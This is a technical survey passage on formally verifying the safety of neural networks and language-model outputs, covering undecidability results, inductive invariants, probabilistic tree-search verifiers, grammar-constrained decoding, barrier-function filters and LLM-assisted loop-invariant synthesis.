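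Schuurmans and colleagues keep the window's length fixed and store an unlimited string outside it. At each step the model reads the window at the front of the string and appends its output to the end, and the window moves forward by one token. If every output is a single token, the memory in use never grows, and the system can only simulate machines whose tape is limited to the length of the input. To simulate every Turing machine, the model must sometimes write two tokens in one step.

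"Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal" translates a small universal Turing machine, which can simulate all others, into 2,027 rules that each map two neighbouring symbols to an output. The paper gives a prompt with which Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly under greedy decoding. Since every possible step is correct, it follows by induction that a run of any number of steps is correct. Testing every case is feasible because there are only 2,027, and the proof assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input.

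### Fixed windows and fixed precision

A question about a model can be undecidable even if the model never reads its own output. In *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, Alsmann and Lange (2025) study whether any input text makes a given state-space model answer "accept". To prove this problem undecidable, they write the complete run of a simple counting machine as the input, so the model only has to check that each step follows from the last. The search is unbounded because the input can be any length, so the proof doesn't need a generation loop.

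Their results depend on precision and length:

| Bits per number | Input length | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Growing with the logarithm of the length | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Constant | Unlimited | PSPACE-complete |
| As the model requires | At most n, with n written in unary | NP-complete |

The PSPACE result is for models in which each channel has its own multiplier, which may depend on the input, as in Mamba. An algorithm can decide the question for these models using memory polynomial in the model's size, though possibly not in polynomial time. This is because a model that accepts any text at all accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the model's size. Writing n in unary means using n marks. In binary, a short description can permit an exponentially long input, and the problem for these models becomes PSPACE-hard.

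*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) similarly studies transformer encoders, which read a text without generating one. It leaves out models that also generate text because almost all such questions about them are easily seen to be undecidable.

A deployed model with a fixed window of n tokens and no memory outside it has finitely many states, so its safety is decidable in principle. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are about Vⁿ possible windows. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000 give about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ windows, far too many to list.

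The fixed window is more useful for a single greedy run because, if the next token depends only on the window, the text repeats forever once the same full window appears twice. A repeated window in a finite run therefore proves that the text never ends, whereas reaching a length limit alone does not.

### Why ordinary sampling leaves no useful invariant

Welleck and colleagues note that softmax gives every token a positive probability in every context. Sampling can therefore produce any finite continuation of a prompt, so an inductive invariant that contains the prompt must contain all of its finite continuations.

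Such an invariant can prove only properties that hold for every possible continuation, such as "the text begins with the prompt", so it cannot exclude an insult or an unmatched bracket. Training doesn't help, since it changes how likely each text is but not which texts are possible. Rounding on a real computer may turn some tiny probabilities into 0, but nobody chose which texts this excludes.

Decoding rules that exclude tokens can create useful invariants. Under greedy decoding, the a–b model turns any text made only of a's into another such text, so "the text contains no b" is inductive. This property is not inductive under ordinary sampling, because b follows a with probability 0.2.

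For a real model, someone would have to check that the decoding rule never takes a text in the candidate set out of the set. Checking one text needs only one forward pass, but the set may contain an enormous number of very different texts. Existing transformer verifiers mostly test robustness to small changes in one given input. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) distinguishes such robustness from its own question, which concerns many generation steps. A designer can instead choose a set and mask any token that would take the text outside it, which avoids the search for a set that is closed without masking.

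### Small failure chances over many tokens

Without an invariant, one can still ask how likely a failure is. If each token has a 0.0001 chance of causing the first failure, the probability of at least one failure in 10,000 tokens is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

For 1,000 tokens it is 9.5%. To keep it below 1% over 10,000 tokens, the chance per token would have to be about one in a million.

This calculation requires the chance of a first failure at each step, not the average number of errors per token. Suppose 1% of texts contain 100 errors each and the others contain none. With 10,000 tokens per text, the average error rate is again 0.0001, but only 1% of texts fail. The 63% figure therefore does not follow from a measured error rate alone. The calculation also assumes that the model cannot undo a failure. This is true of a purchase or a deleted file, but not of an arithmetic slip that the model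 notices and corrects.

If texts can end early, fewer of them fail. With a 0.001 chance of ending and a 0.0001 chance of failing at each step, the probability of failing before the end is 0.0001/0.0011, or about 9%.

A supermartingale can turn such reasoning into a certificate. In the a–b model, let a text fail when b appears. Define B as 2/3 for an unfinished text made only of a's, 1 for any text that contains b, and 0 for a finished text without b. The average of B after one more step from an unfinished text of a's is

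0.7 · 2/3 + 0.2 · 1 + 0.1 · 0 = 2/3.

B does not rise on average, so the probability of failure is at most 2/3, and in this case it is exactly 2/3. For a large language model, B would have to bound the probability of failure from every context, including unusual ones that the model might generate.

### What verifiers have proved about generated text

Verifiers have instead started from a single prompt and explored the tree of possible responses. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) keeps a list of partial texts with their probabilities, repeatedly extends the most likely one by every possible token, and checks finished responses against the property. The lower bound on the probability that a response satisfies the property is the total probability of the responses found to satisfy it. The upper bound adds the probability of everything still unresolved.

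The a–b model shows how the bounds narrow. Suppose b is forbidden and the verifier rejects a text as soon as b appears. Wadhwa and colleagues allow this shortcut for violations that later tokens cannot undo. After the verifier extends "a", the good total is 0.1, the bad total is 0.2 and 0.7 is unresolved, so the probability of a good text is between 0.1 and 0.8. Extending "aa" narrows this to between 0.17 and 0.66. After ten extensions the bounds are 0.324 and 0.352, on either side of the true value of 1/3.

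Wadhwa and colleagues applied the method to five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, testing for leaked private data, insecure code and toxic language. They call a prompt risky if the probability of a good response is below a chosen threshold. Their method certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling-based verifier, with fewer passes through the model.

Long responses are harder to verify because each one is very unlikely. A 200-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.9 has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. If the verifier stops once a text's probability falls to one in a million, it leaves this response unresolved, even though every token in it is likely.

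Gross and colleagues limit the tree more strictly. At each step they keep the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, up to a maximum of k tokens. They verified between 2 and 10 generated tokens on models with up to 7 billion parameters. The largest tree, for five tokens from Mistral-7B, had 260,351 states. Extracting it from the model took more than six hours, and building and checking it took about seven more. In another check, which followed the opening words of *Lolita*, Gemma-7B produced text close to the original with a probability of 0.33, compared with 0.06 for Gemma-2B.

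These probabilities are exact only for the reduced tree. With a share of 0.8 at each of five steps, the tree may keep as little as 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the total probability. The full model may therefore still produce the unwanted text even when the result is zero. In one comparison with two generated tokens, limiting the choice to nine candidates lowered the reported probability from 0.005 to 0.004.

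*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* gives an interval to account for the discarded probability. Its smaller test model has a vocabulary of 53 tokens and plans the manufacture of machine parts. After training on 15% of the data, the model got every test plan right under greedy decoding, but on average only 90.7% of its probability went to complete plans that the verifier explored. The rest went to unlikely continuations, some of which may also be correct. The researchers built and checked 37,554 trees across eight versions of this model.

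They also tested a model with 87 million parameters that writes chemical formulas as text. For 200 prompts and outputs of at most 20 tokens, the trees had 13,150 states on average, out of roughly 10⁶⁸ possible sequences of that length. On the 90 prompts with at least one valid molecule in the tree, complete but chemically invalid strings accounted for about two-thirds of the probability of finishing. They have not tested much longer outputs.

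All these results concern individual prompts. To cover more prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues verified a random sample of adversarial contexts, such as hostile system prompts placed around the same request. For every model and task, they concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the contexts in their distribution were risky. This statistical guarantee applies only to prompts drawn from that distribution, so an attacker who chooses prompts differently may succeed more often.

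## Keeping an invariant by restricting the next token

In constrained decoding, a designer chooses a set of texts as the invariant. At each step, software enforces it by giving probability 0 to every token that would take the text outside that set.

The usual invariant is that the text is completable, meaning that some continuation makes it valid. Validity itself would be a poor choice. In JSON, a common notation for structured data, an unfinished text is nearly always invalid because it has an open bracket or quotation mark.

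### Induction over tokens

Let the state be the text written since the prompt, and let the mask (the list of permitted tokens) allow the end token only after a valid text. The three conditions for a safety proof then hold:

- Initiation: the empty text is completable if the format has at least one valid text.
- Consecution: the mask blocks every token after which no continuation would be valid.
- Exclusion: a bad state is a finished but invalid text, and the end token never follows an invalid text.

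This argument doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it holds for any model, prompt or length. Ordinary sampling leaves no useful invariant because every token is possible, whereas the mask rules out tokens that would break the invariant. The software has to apply the mask before any rule that discards unlikely tokens. Otherwise, a rule that keeps the 50 most likely tokens might discard every permitted one.

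### A nested list

Suppose a list is a pair of round brackets around zero or more comma-separated items, where each item is 1 or another list. Then `()`, `(1,1)` and `(1,(1))` are valid. The vocabulary is `(`, `)`, `,`, `1`, `))` and the end token.

The software needs to remember only the last symbol and the depth d, which is the number of open brackets:

| Last symbol | Permitted tokens |
|---|---|
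| none yet | `(` |
| `(` | `1`, `(`, `)`, and `))` if d ≥ 2 |
| `1`, or `)` with d ≥ 1 | `,`, `)`, and `))` if d ≥ 2 |
| `,` | `1`, `(` |
| `)` with d = 0 | end |

Each step of generation then goes as follows:

1. Find the permitted tokens for the current state.
2. Set the probability of all other tokens to 0 and divide the remaining probabilities by their sum.
3. Sample a token.
4. Update the state with every symbol in that token.

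Suppose that after `(1` the network gives `))` a probability of 0.4, `,` 0.3, `)` 0.2 and `1` 0.1. The depth is 1, so only `,` and `)` are permitted, and their probabilities rescale to 0.6 and 0.4. After `((1`, the depth is 2, so `))` is permitted too. The same network probabilities then rescale to 0.44 for `))`, 0.33 for `,` and 0.22 for `)`.

The token `))` contains two grammar symbols. Software that checked only the first bracket would allow the token after `(1` and produce the unbalanced `(1))`. A token can also contain only part of a symbol, such as `tru` from `true`. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) calls this mismatch between tokens and symbols the main source of complexity in such software.

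If lists could not contain other lists, the depth would never exceed 1 and the five rows of the table would be the states of a finite automaton. For regular formats like this, software can store one mask per state in advance and look it up at each step, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes. Nested formats are context-free and need a parser with a stack. A counter can serve as the stack here because there is only one kind of bracket, but with several kinds the parser also has to remember the order in which they opened.

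### Dead ends

The proof also requires at least one permitted token in every state that generation can reach. An exact mask always provides one. If the text is already valid, the mask permits the end token. If the text is not yet valid but can be completed, some sequence of tokens completes it, and the mask permits the first token of that sequence.

This assumes that some sequence of tokens in the vocabulary spells the completion. Grammars describe strings of characters, so a completion might exist that no sequence of tokens spells. Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, avoid the problem by assuming that every character is also a token.

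A mask that checks only the tokens written so far can lead to a dead end. Suppose the format is three digits in increasing order, such as `2,5,8`. The mask allows `7,9` because 9 is greater than 7, but then no digit is large enough to come third. A mask that checked whether the output could still be completed would have blocked the 9. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that simple constrained generation assumes an acceptable next token exists, and that a decoder without this assumption has to backtrack.

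A mask can also block too many tokens. An ordinary compiler, for example, can't serve as the mask because it rejects almost every unfinished program.

Both mistakes occur in practice. Bhat and colleagues cite earlier findings that some optimised algorithms allowed invalid texts and others blocked valid ones. They wrote a machine-checked proof in Lean that a corrected version of the GreatGramma algorithm allows a token exactly when the text can still be completed. While writing the proof, they found that the published construction could allow the end token in the middle of an unfinished symbol. The proof assumes that a space or line break can separate any two symbols without changing the meaning, which may be false for Python.

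### Finishing within a budget

In the list example, a model could write `(` forever, and the text would remain completable at every step. The invariant guarantees that the text is valid if it stops, but not that it stops. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) raised the token limit from 512 to 4,096 in JSON experiments, but the share of valid outputs stayed well below 100%. The models could keep opening new objects and lists without closing them.

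A stronger invariant solves this by requiring that the text can be made valid within the remaining tokens. The software computes the smallest number of tokens needed to finish from each state and blocks any token that would leave too few to finish. After `((1` with two tokens left, not counting the end token, it blocks the comma, because finishing would then take two more tokens (`1` and `))`) and only one would remain. It still allows `)` and `))`. The number of tokens left falls by one at each step but never drops below the number needed, so the text is valid by the time none are left.

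*Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) proves that any less restrictive mask would fail to guarantee this. On the formats tested, the budget had no effect until the last 17 to 38 tokens. If even the shortest valid text exceeds the budget, the software can report this before generation starts. Kato and Tarashima (2026), in *TruncProof*, approximate the smallest number of tokens for JSON. The method in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) keeps one checked completion in reserve and departs from it only for a token that also has a checked completion.

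The budget makes a runaway list end correctly, but the list may still be useless.

### The cost of current engines

Vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, and checking each one from scratch can take seconds per step. Engines therefore do most of the checking in advance. For each parser state, XGrammar sorts the tokens into those it can always allow, those it can always block and those whose validity depends on the rest of the stack. Only the last group needs checking during generation. After `1` in the list example, that group contains only `))`.

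Agents that call external tools make this harder, because each request may come with a different set of tools. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lets the model write freely until it produces a tag that opens a tool call, then enforces the format of that tool's arguments before returning to free text. Preparing a grammar took about 10 milliseconds, compared with over 1,000 for the original XGrammar, and total response times were within 6% of those for unconstrained generation.

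*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a JSON constraint slowed generation by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27 on two models with 8 billion parameters, less than the predicted factor of at least 2. The grammars of full programming languages take longer to enforce. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports that XGrammar took 26 to 649 milliseconds per token in its tests, and presents a method up to 700 times faster on such grammars.

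### Programs that compile

A program can have correct syntax and still fail to compile. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) found that 94% of the compile errors in their models' TypeScript programs were type errors, such as passing a number to a function that takes text.

Their mask allows a token only if the program so far can still be completed into a well-typed one. Suppose `num` is a number and the program so far ends in `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` expects text, so a closing bracket would be an error. The software searches for operations that turn a number into text and finds `.toString()`, so it allows a full stop. The search skips very complicated types so that it always finishes. The mask therefore blocks some valid programs, but it never leads to a dead end.

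They tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on two sets of programming problems. The table adds up the results for all six. The "perfect syntax" column assumes that a syntax mask would have repaired every program with a syntax error.

| Problem set | Programs | Compile errors, unconstrained | Perfect syntax | Type mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 3,816 | 292 | 259 | 94 |
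| MBPP | 2,304 | 248 | 233 | 117 |

Averaged over the models, the type mask removed 75% of the errors on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. The paper also gives 74.8% and 56.0%, which do not quite match its detailed results. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by 3.5% in relative terms. Generation took 39% longer on HumanEval and 52% longer on MBPP.

These figures don't show whether the mask would have spoiled any good programs. The tool supports only part of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without the mask and regenerated only the others.

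The proof covers only programs that the model finishes writing, and the researchers attribute the remaining errors to programs that reached the time or token limit. In one case, the mask stopped a model from calling `.sort` on a number. The model generated `.toString` instead and then added one call after another without finishing.

### How masking changes the probabilities

Masking changes how likely a model is to produce one valid text rather than another. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits, where a string that starts with 0 may contain only zeros. The 17 valid strings are 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. If the original model picks every digit at random, all 17 are equally likely, so 00000 makes up 1/17 of its valid strings. With the mask, 00000 appears half the time, because the first digit is 0 with probability ½ and the mask then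 forces the rest to be 0.

A formula in *AdapTrack* (2025) explains the difference. Masking divides the original probability of a text by the share of probability that the mask kept at each step. For 00000, the original probability is 1/32 and the mask kept half at each of the last four steps, which gives

(1/32) / (½)⁴ = ½.

An exact correction would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the unmasked model would then finish a valid text. That chance is 1/16 after an initial 0 and 1 after an initial 1, which restores the ratio of 1 to 16. According to *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025), this calculation is intractable for real programs because it sums over all possible continuations.

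Generating without a mask and discarding invalid texts also gives the right probabilities. In the example, 17 of 32 attempts succeed, but success may be very rare when the format is long and strict. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses a Markov chain that repeatedly revises a text at random. Every sample is valid, and the probabilities get closer to the correct ones the longer the chain runs.

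The effect on quality varies. *Inference for Reasoning Models* concludes that the main drawback of constraints is now lower accuracy, not lower speed. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that accuracy can drop significantly when a mask forces the model to split text into unusual tokens. The type mask, by contrast, increased the number of correct programs. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* proves that, with greedy decoding, the masked and unmasked texts are identical up to the first token the mask rejects, so a mask cannot harm an answer that would have been valid without it.

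### What formal rules can express

A grammar can limit what an agent does. If the grammar contains no call that deletes files, the agent cannot make one, whatever the prompt, as long as the surrounding software executes only calls in the permitted format. The agent could still name the wrong city in a valid weather request or send a false or harmful message with a permitted email tool.

Some rules about meaning are formal too. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sum of odd numbers with an even total. After `1+2`, its method blocks another `+`, which would leave the even number 2 in the sum, but allows a second 2, because the text could continue to `1+221`. The paper also uses the method to generate programs equivalent to a given one. For such rules it is undecidable in general whether a completion exists, even if every finished program is easy to check, so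 the method may have to approximate the set of possible programs.

Nobody has a formal rule that separates true statements from false ones, or harmless texts from harmful ones. Without such a definition of "valid", a mask cannot be computed to block the tokens after which no valid completion exists.

### Learned tests of safety

Some researchers use a trained classifier in place of the missing definition. In CBF-LLM, which Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) describe in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, a classifier gives each text x a score h(x), and texts with h(x) ≥ 0 count as acceptable. The filter allows a token only if the new text x′ satisfies

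h(x′) ≥ γ·h(x),

where γ is a constant from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.8, a text that scores 0.5 cannot fall below 0.4 in one step. If h(x) ≥ 0 then h(x′) ≥ 0, so the acceptable texts form an inductive invariant. This is a barrier certificate with the sign reversed, and the filter enforces its condition much as a shield does for a controller.

The experiment aimed for positive text, as scored by a sentiment classifier. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, continued 50 short openings for up to 30 tokens, and a separate language model rated how positive the results were. The average rating was 0.242 without the filter and between 0.350 and 0.385 with it for values of γ up to 0.8. This improvement was modest even though the filter never let the classifier's score become negative. With γ = 1, where the score may never fall, the average rating reached 0.660, but one text deteriorated into hashtags such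 as "#lovely #fun".

The classifier was trained on whole texts, but the filter applies it to unfinished ones. Miyaoka and Inoue note that the filter may block "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" before the sentence turns positive. A classifier also comes with no proof that an acceptable next token always exists, so the filter could end up rejecting every token.

Other methods apply the test to the vectors inside the network. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) learns a polytope that separates the vectors of safe texts from those of unsafe ones. If a vector falls outside the polytope during generation, the method looks for the smallest change that moves it back in, and the network continues from there. On test data, the polytope classified between 84% and 91% of texts correctly, depending on the model. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma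 and colleagues, 2026) allows curved boundaries and computes the correction with a formula, which made steering 58 to 79 times faster. The paper reports far fewer successful attacks, but states that its guarantee depends on whether the learned boundary captures the intended property.

That dependence is hard to remove. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* proves, for an idealised continuous-time language model, that control over the first token is enough to turn any function that meets mild assumptions into a barrier. The theorem would hold equally for a score that measures toxicity or formality. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) add a safety margin to this approach in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*. They too say that their guarantees apply to the idealised model and the score, not to a deployed language model.

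The filter guarantees consecution, but exclusion requires that no harmful text passes the test. Measuring the test's accuracy on a sample cannot prove this. A verifier could check the neural certificates for controllers because the bad states were described exactly, but there is no exact description of harmful text for a verifier to use.

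## Why suitable invariants are hard to find

With constrained decoding, the designer chooses the invariant first and the software makes every text obey it. A trained recurrent network or controller has no invariant built in, so someone has to search for one. The search can fail because no algorithm succeeds on every network, because the invariant has a shape that verifiers handle badly, because nobody knows what the hidden units represent, or because checking each candidate takes too long. It can also fail because the property is false, in which case no suitable invariant exists.

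### Recurrent networks as computers

Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, proved that recurrent networks with rational weights can simulate every Turing machine. The networks' units use the function σ, which leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1. Two ReLUs can compute it, since σ(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1).

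The network has to store an unlimited tape in a fixed number of units. It cuts the tape at the machine's current position, which gives two stacks of symbols, and stores each stack as one number q in base 4. A 0 on the stack becomes the digit 1, and a 1 becomes the digit 3. A stack with 1 on top and 0 below it is therefore q = 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. The network needs only simple formulas to use it:

- σ(4q − 2) reads the top symbol. Here it gives σ(1.25) = 1.
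- 4q − 3 removes a 1 from the top. Here it leaves 1/4, a stack that contains only a 0.
- q/4 + 3/4 puts another 1 on top. Here it gives 61/64.

In base 4, q is below 1/2 if the top symbol is 0 and at least 3/4 if it is 1. Because of this gap, a continuous function such as σ can distinguish the two cases exactly.

A network of 1,058 units can simulate a universal Turing machine. An algorithm that could decide whether a given unit ever reaches 0 would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. Whether such a network ever settles into a fixed state is also undecidable. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) lists further undecidable questions, including whether two recurrent language models with ReLU units are equivalent.

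The same difficulty arises if the controller has no memory, because the plant can store the tape. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) proved in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* that it is undecidable whether a loop with a feedforward ReLU controller eventually reaches a given condition. This holds even for a plant without randomness, and even if either the plant or the controller is linear. The properties they study are decidable for a fixed number of steps, but deciding them is PSPACE-hard.

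Hosseini and colleagues found a mistake in the 2022 journal version of this result. Its proof builds a step function from ReLUs, which is impossible because ReLU networks can only compute continuous functions. Their own proof for controllers with memory uses a recurrent network that simulates a Turing machine and a plant that only stores the network's last output. It is undecidable whether that output ever exceeds a threshold. This loop has only one run, so a method that could always decide safety would also decide whether the output ever exceeds the threshold.

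These results also imply that some safe networks of this kind have no invariant made of finitely many polyhedra with rational coordinates. If every safe network had one, one program could list all such sets and check each, while another ran the network and looked for a violation. One of the two would always finish, so together they would decide whether the network is safe, which is undecidable. The same argument applies to any other kind of description that a program can list and check.

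### Finite precision

Real computers cannot run this construction for long, because a standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits, enough for 12 digits in base 4. According to the textbook *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), recurrent networks with threshold units, finite precision and a constant amount of work per symbol can recognise only regular languages, the ones that finite automata recognise.

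Training is also unlikely to produce such a network. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) points out that gradient descent rarely finds such solutions and that the encoding is very sensitive to small changes in the weights. Removing a symbol multiplies any error in q by 4, so an error of one millionth grows to about a quarter after nine removals. The values of q for a stack with 0 on top and a stack with 1 on top are separated by a gap of the same size.

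This objection is convincing as an account of trained networks, but it doesn't make invariants easy to find. A program could in principle check every state if there are finitely many, but even small networks have far too many. A fast alternative is unlikely, because the question that Alsmann and Lange studied remains PSPACE-hard at constant precision. They proved this by translating formulas of temporal logic into state-space models.

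Finite precision can also break a proof about exact numbers. Take a network with the rule

x′ = 0.6x − 0.8y, y′ = 0.8x + 0.6y.

Each step rotates the point (x, y) by about 53 degrees around the centre without changing its distance from the centre. The disk of radius 1 is therefore inductive, and a run from (1, 0) never reaches a distance of 1.01. On a computer that rounds to one decimal place, the run goes from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8) and then to (−0.3, 1.0), because the exact values −0.28 and 0.96 both round away from zero. That point is 1.04 from the centre, so the rounded network violates the 1.01 bound that the exact network satisfies.

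Finer rounding makes each error smaller, but a rotation never shrinks old errors, so they can still add up over many steps. A contracting network is safer because it shrinks old errors. The bound on deviations caused by small input changes then also covers rounding errors, and a verifier can include this bound as a margin in the proof.

### A disk but no polygon

The rotation also shows that a simple invariant can be hard for a verifier to use. A ReLU network can compute the rotation because z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), but ReLU verifiers work most easily with linear constraints, and the disk is defined by a quadratic one, x² + y² ≤ 1. No finite union of polygons can replace the disk, even if some of the polygons are unbounded.

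The proof uses the fact that the rotation angle is an irrational multiple of π, so a run comes arbitrarily close to every point on its circle. Suppose a set I is inductive, contains (1, 0) and consists of finitely many polygons with their edges included.

1. If I contains a point at distance r from the centre, it contains the whole run from that point. Since I includes its edges, it also contains every point that the run approaches, which is the whole circle of radius r.
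2. Suppose I leaves out some point at distance 1.01. By step 1, it leaves out that entire circle. Let s be the largest radius below 1.01 whose circle lies in I. It is at least 1, because I contains (1, 0).
3. No point at a distance between s and 1.01 is in I, so every point on the circle of radius s is on the edge of I.
4. The edge of I consists of finitely many straight pieces, and a straight line meets a circle at most twice. Only finitely many points of the circle can therefore be on the edge, which contradicts step 3.

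The same reasoning works for every other radius, so the only such set is the whole plane. Fijalkow, Lefaucheux and colleagues give a rotation of this kind as an example of a loop without a useful polyhedral invariant in *On the Monniaux Problem in Abstract Interpretation* (2019). This result depends on requiring the set to be inductive. A regular 23-sided polygon drawn around the unit circle contains the whole run and excludes every point at distance 1.01 from the origin, but it is not inductive because one step moves its corners outside it.

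But an exact rotation is a special case. If each step also shortened the vector by 1%, a regular polygon with 23 sides would be inductive. If it shortened the vector by only 0.01%, 223 sides would be enough. Polyhedra work for most rotations that also shrink the vector, but they may need more faces when the shrinking is slower. In higher dimensions, the number of faces can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

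For loops that repeatedly multiply a vector by a single matrix, Fijalkow and colleagues give an algorithm that decides whether some invariant that is a closed finite union of polyhedra proves a given bad point unreachable from a given start. The algorithm runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of variables. If each step may use either of two matrices, the question is undecidable, even with 27 variables. A linear recurrent layer whose input selects the matrix has this form. The undecidability result allows arbitrary matrices, so it does not settle the question for Mamba, where each channel has its own multiplier.

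Allowing curved shapes makes a large difference for single matrices. *Semialgebraic Invariant Synthesis for the Kannan-Lipton Orbit Problem* (2017) considers sets described by polynomial inequalities, such as the disk. An algorithm can decide whether such a set proves the bad point unreachable, using memory polynomial in the size of the problem. Cases where the point is unreachable but no such set proves it are "rare" in a precise mathematical sense. Almagor and colleagues extended this work to more complicated bad regions and broader families of sets in *O-Minimal Invariants for Discrete-Time Dynamical Systems* (2018).

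Many program analysers look for a convex polyhedron, a single region with flat faces and no dents. *The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems* (Monniaux, 2026) proves that no algorithm can always decide whether a suitable polyhedron exists for a program with linear arithmetic, even with six numerical variables. The proof builds a program that simulates a counting machine and records the time t and y = t(t + 1)/2, so its states follow a parabola. States below the parabola can lead to a bad state, but the program never visits them, so the safety property always holds.

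If the machine halts, the run has finitely many states and a bounded polyhedron can enclose them safely. If it runs forever, any polyhedron that contains infinitely many of the states must extend forever in some direction. The parabola eventually rises faster than any straight line, so the polyhedron also contains points below the curve and fails to prove safety. A suitable polyhedron therefore exists exactly when the machine halts.

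A search that lists all polyhedra and checks them one by one will find a suitable one if it exists, but may run forever if it doesn't. A template fixes the directions of the faces in advance. This makes the question decidable for programs with linear arithmetic, but the search may miss an invariant that needs other directions. Monniaux also notes that existing heuristics are fragile. An analyser may prove a property, then fail to prove it after a programmer adds a calculation that has no effect on the property.

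### What a variable is for

In an ordinary program, the purpose of a variable often suggests an invariant. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives a loop in which j counts from 1 to m and each pass raises or lowers a by 1. The task is to prove that a ends between −m and m. Someone who recognises j as a counter will see that j − 1 passes have finished, so a must lie between −(j − 1) and j − 1. A hidden unit in a trained network has no programmer-assigned purpose to suggest an invariant in this way.

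Language models that write invariants can be used to test how much this matters. The model proposes a candidate, and a solver checks initiation, consecution and whether the candidate proves the property, so a wrong guess wastes time but cannot lead to a false proof.

Success rates have risen quickly. In *Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models*, Kamath, Senthilnathan and colleagues (2023) obtained correct invariants from GPT-4 for 293 of 469 single-loop C programs. In *Loop Invariant Generation*, Bharti, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's reasoning models o1, o1-mini and o3-mini on a standard benchmark of 133 problems. Each model solved all 133, while the best earlier method had solved 107. Each needed fewer than 1.4 proposals per problem on average.

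Li and colleagues ran their method five times on each of 460 programs. With GPT-4.1, it solved 445 at least once and succeeded in 93.1% of all attempts. On 50 harder programs with nonlinear properties, the best models solved 47. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones can probably do better.

The method of Li and colleagues helps the model correct its reasoning. In the counting example, GPT-4o generated the right bounds on a but left out j ≤ m + 1. The proof it gave when prompted included the step that j must equal m + 1 when the loop ends. The tool translated this step into a formula, and a solver showed that the known condition, j > m, does not imply it. With this feedback, the model added the missing bound and the proof succeeded.

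Consecution is the hardest condition for language models too. In *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025) asked GPT-4o for formulas that satisfied one condition at a time. It succeeded in 45% of cases for initiation, 40% for the final property and 15% for consecution. Their best setup found a full invariant for 78% of problems, but the models repaired at most 16% of failed ones.

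These experiments weaken the argument from missing intent, at least if intent means informative names. Many of the test programs use variable names such as x, y and k, so the models must have worked out the relationships from the code. A small recurrent network can also be written as a short piece of code, and a' = ReLU(b), b' = ReLU(0.5a) is no harder to read than the loop above.

Values in larger networks can depend on one another in more complicated ways than in the counting example, where each variable changes by 1 at every pass. In a plain recurrent layer with 32 units, every new value can depend on all 32 old ones, through a total of 1,024 learned weights. Language models already have trouble when a proof depends on several relationships at once. In one failed case from Li and colleagues, two bounds together showed that one branch of a loop could never run. GPT-4.1 missed this, and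 its attempted repairs dealt with negative values that the branch would have produced.

All four studies concern source code, so their success rates do not apply to trained weights. The closest counterparts for networks base their guesses on behaviour. L* builds an automaton from a network's responses to queries, and the learners in the section on certificates fit a function to sampled states. Neither approach requires knowing what a hidden unit means, so missing intent hinders people and language models more than these methods.

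### The cost of checking guesses

A solver has only a few cases to check for a program loop with a few branches. Bharti and colleagues limited each solver query to 5 seconds, and a whole problem took 14 to 55 seconds on average, including the language model's time. Checking a candidate invariant for a network is NP-complete in general, and a step with 32 ReLUs has about 4.3 billion on/off patterns. In Jacoby and colleagues' experiments, such checks took 85% of the runtime.

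A search also produces many wrong candidates. When Akhond and colleagues gave GPT-4o instructions but no examples, it solved 27% of problems within 10 candidates and 49% within 50. Reasoning models need fewer candidates, but checking each one is no faster.

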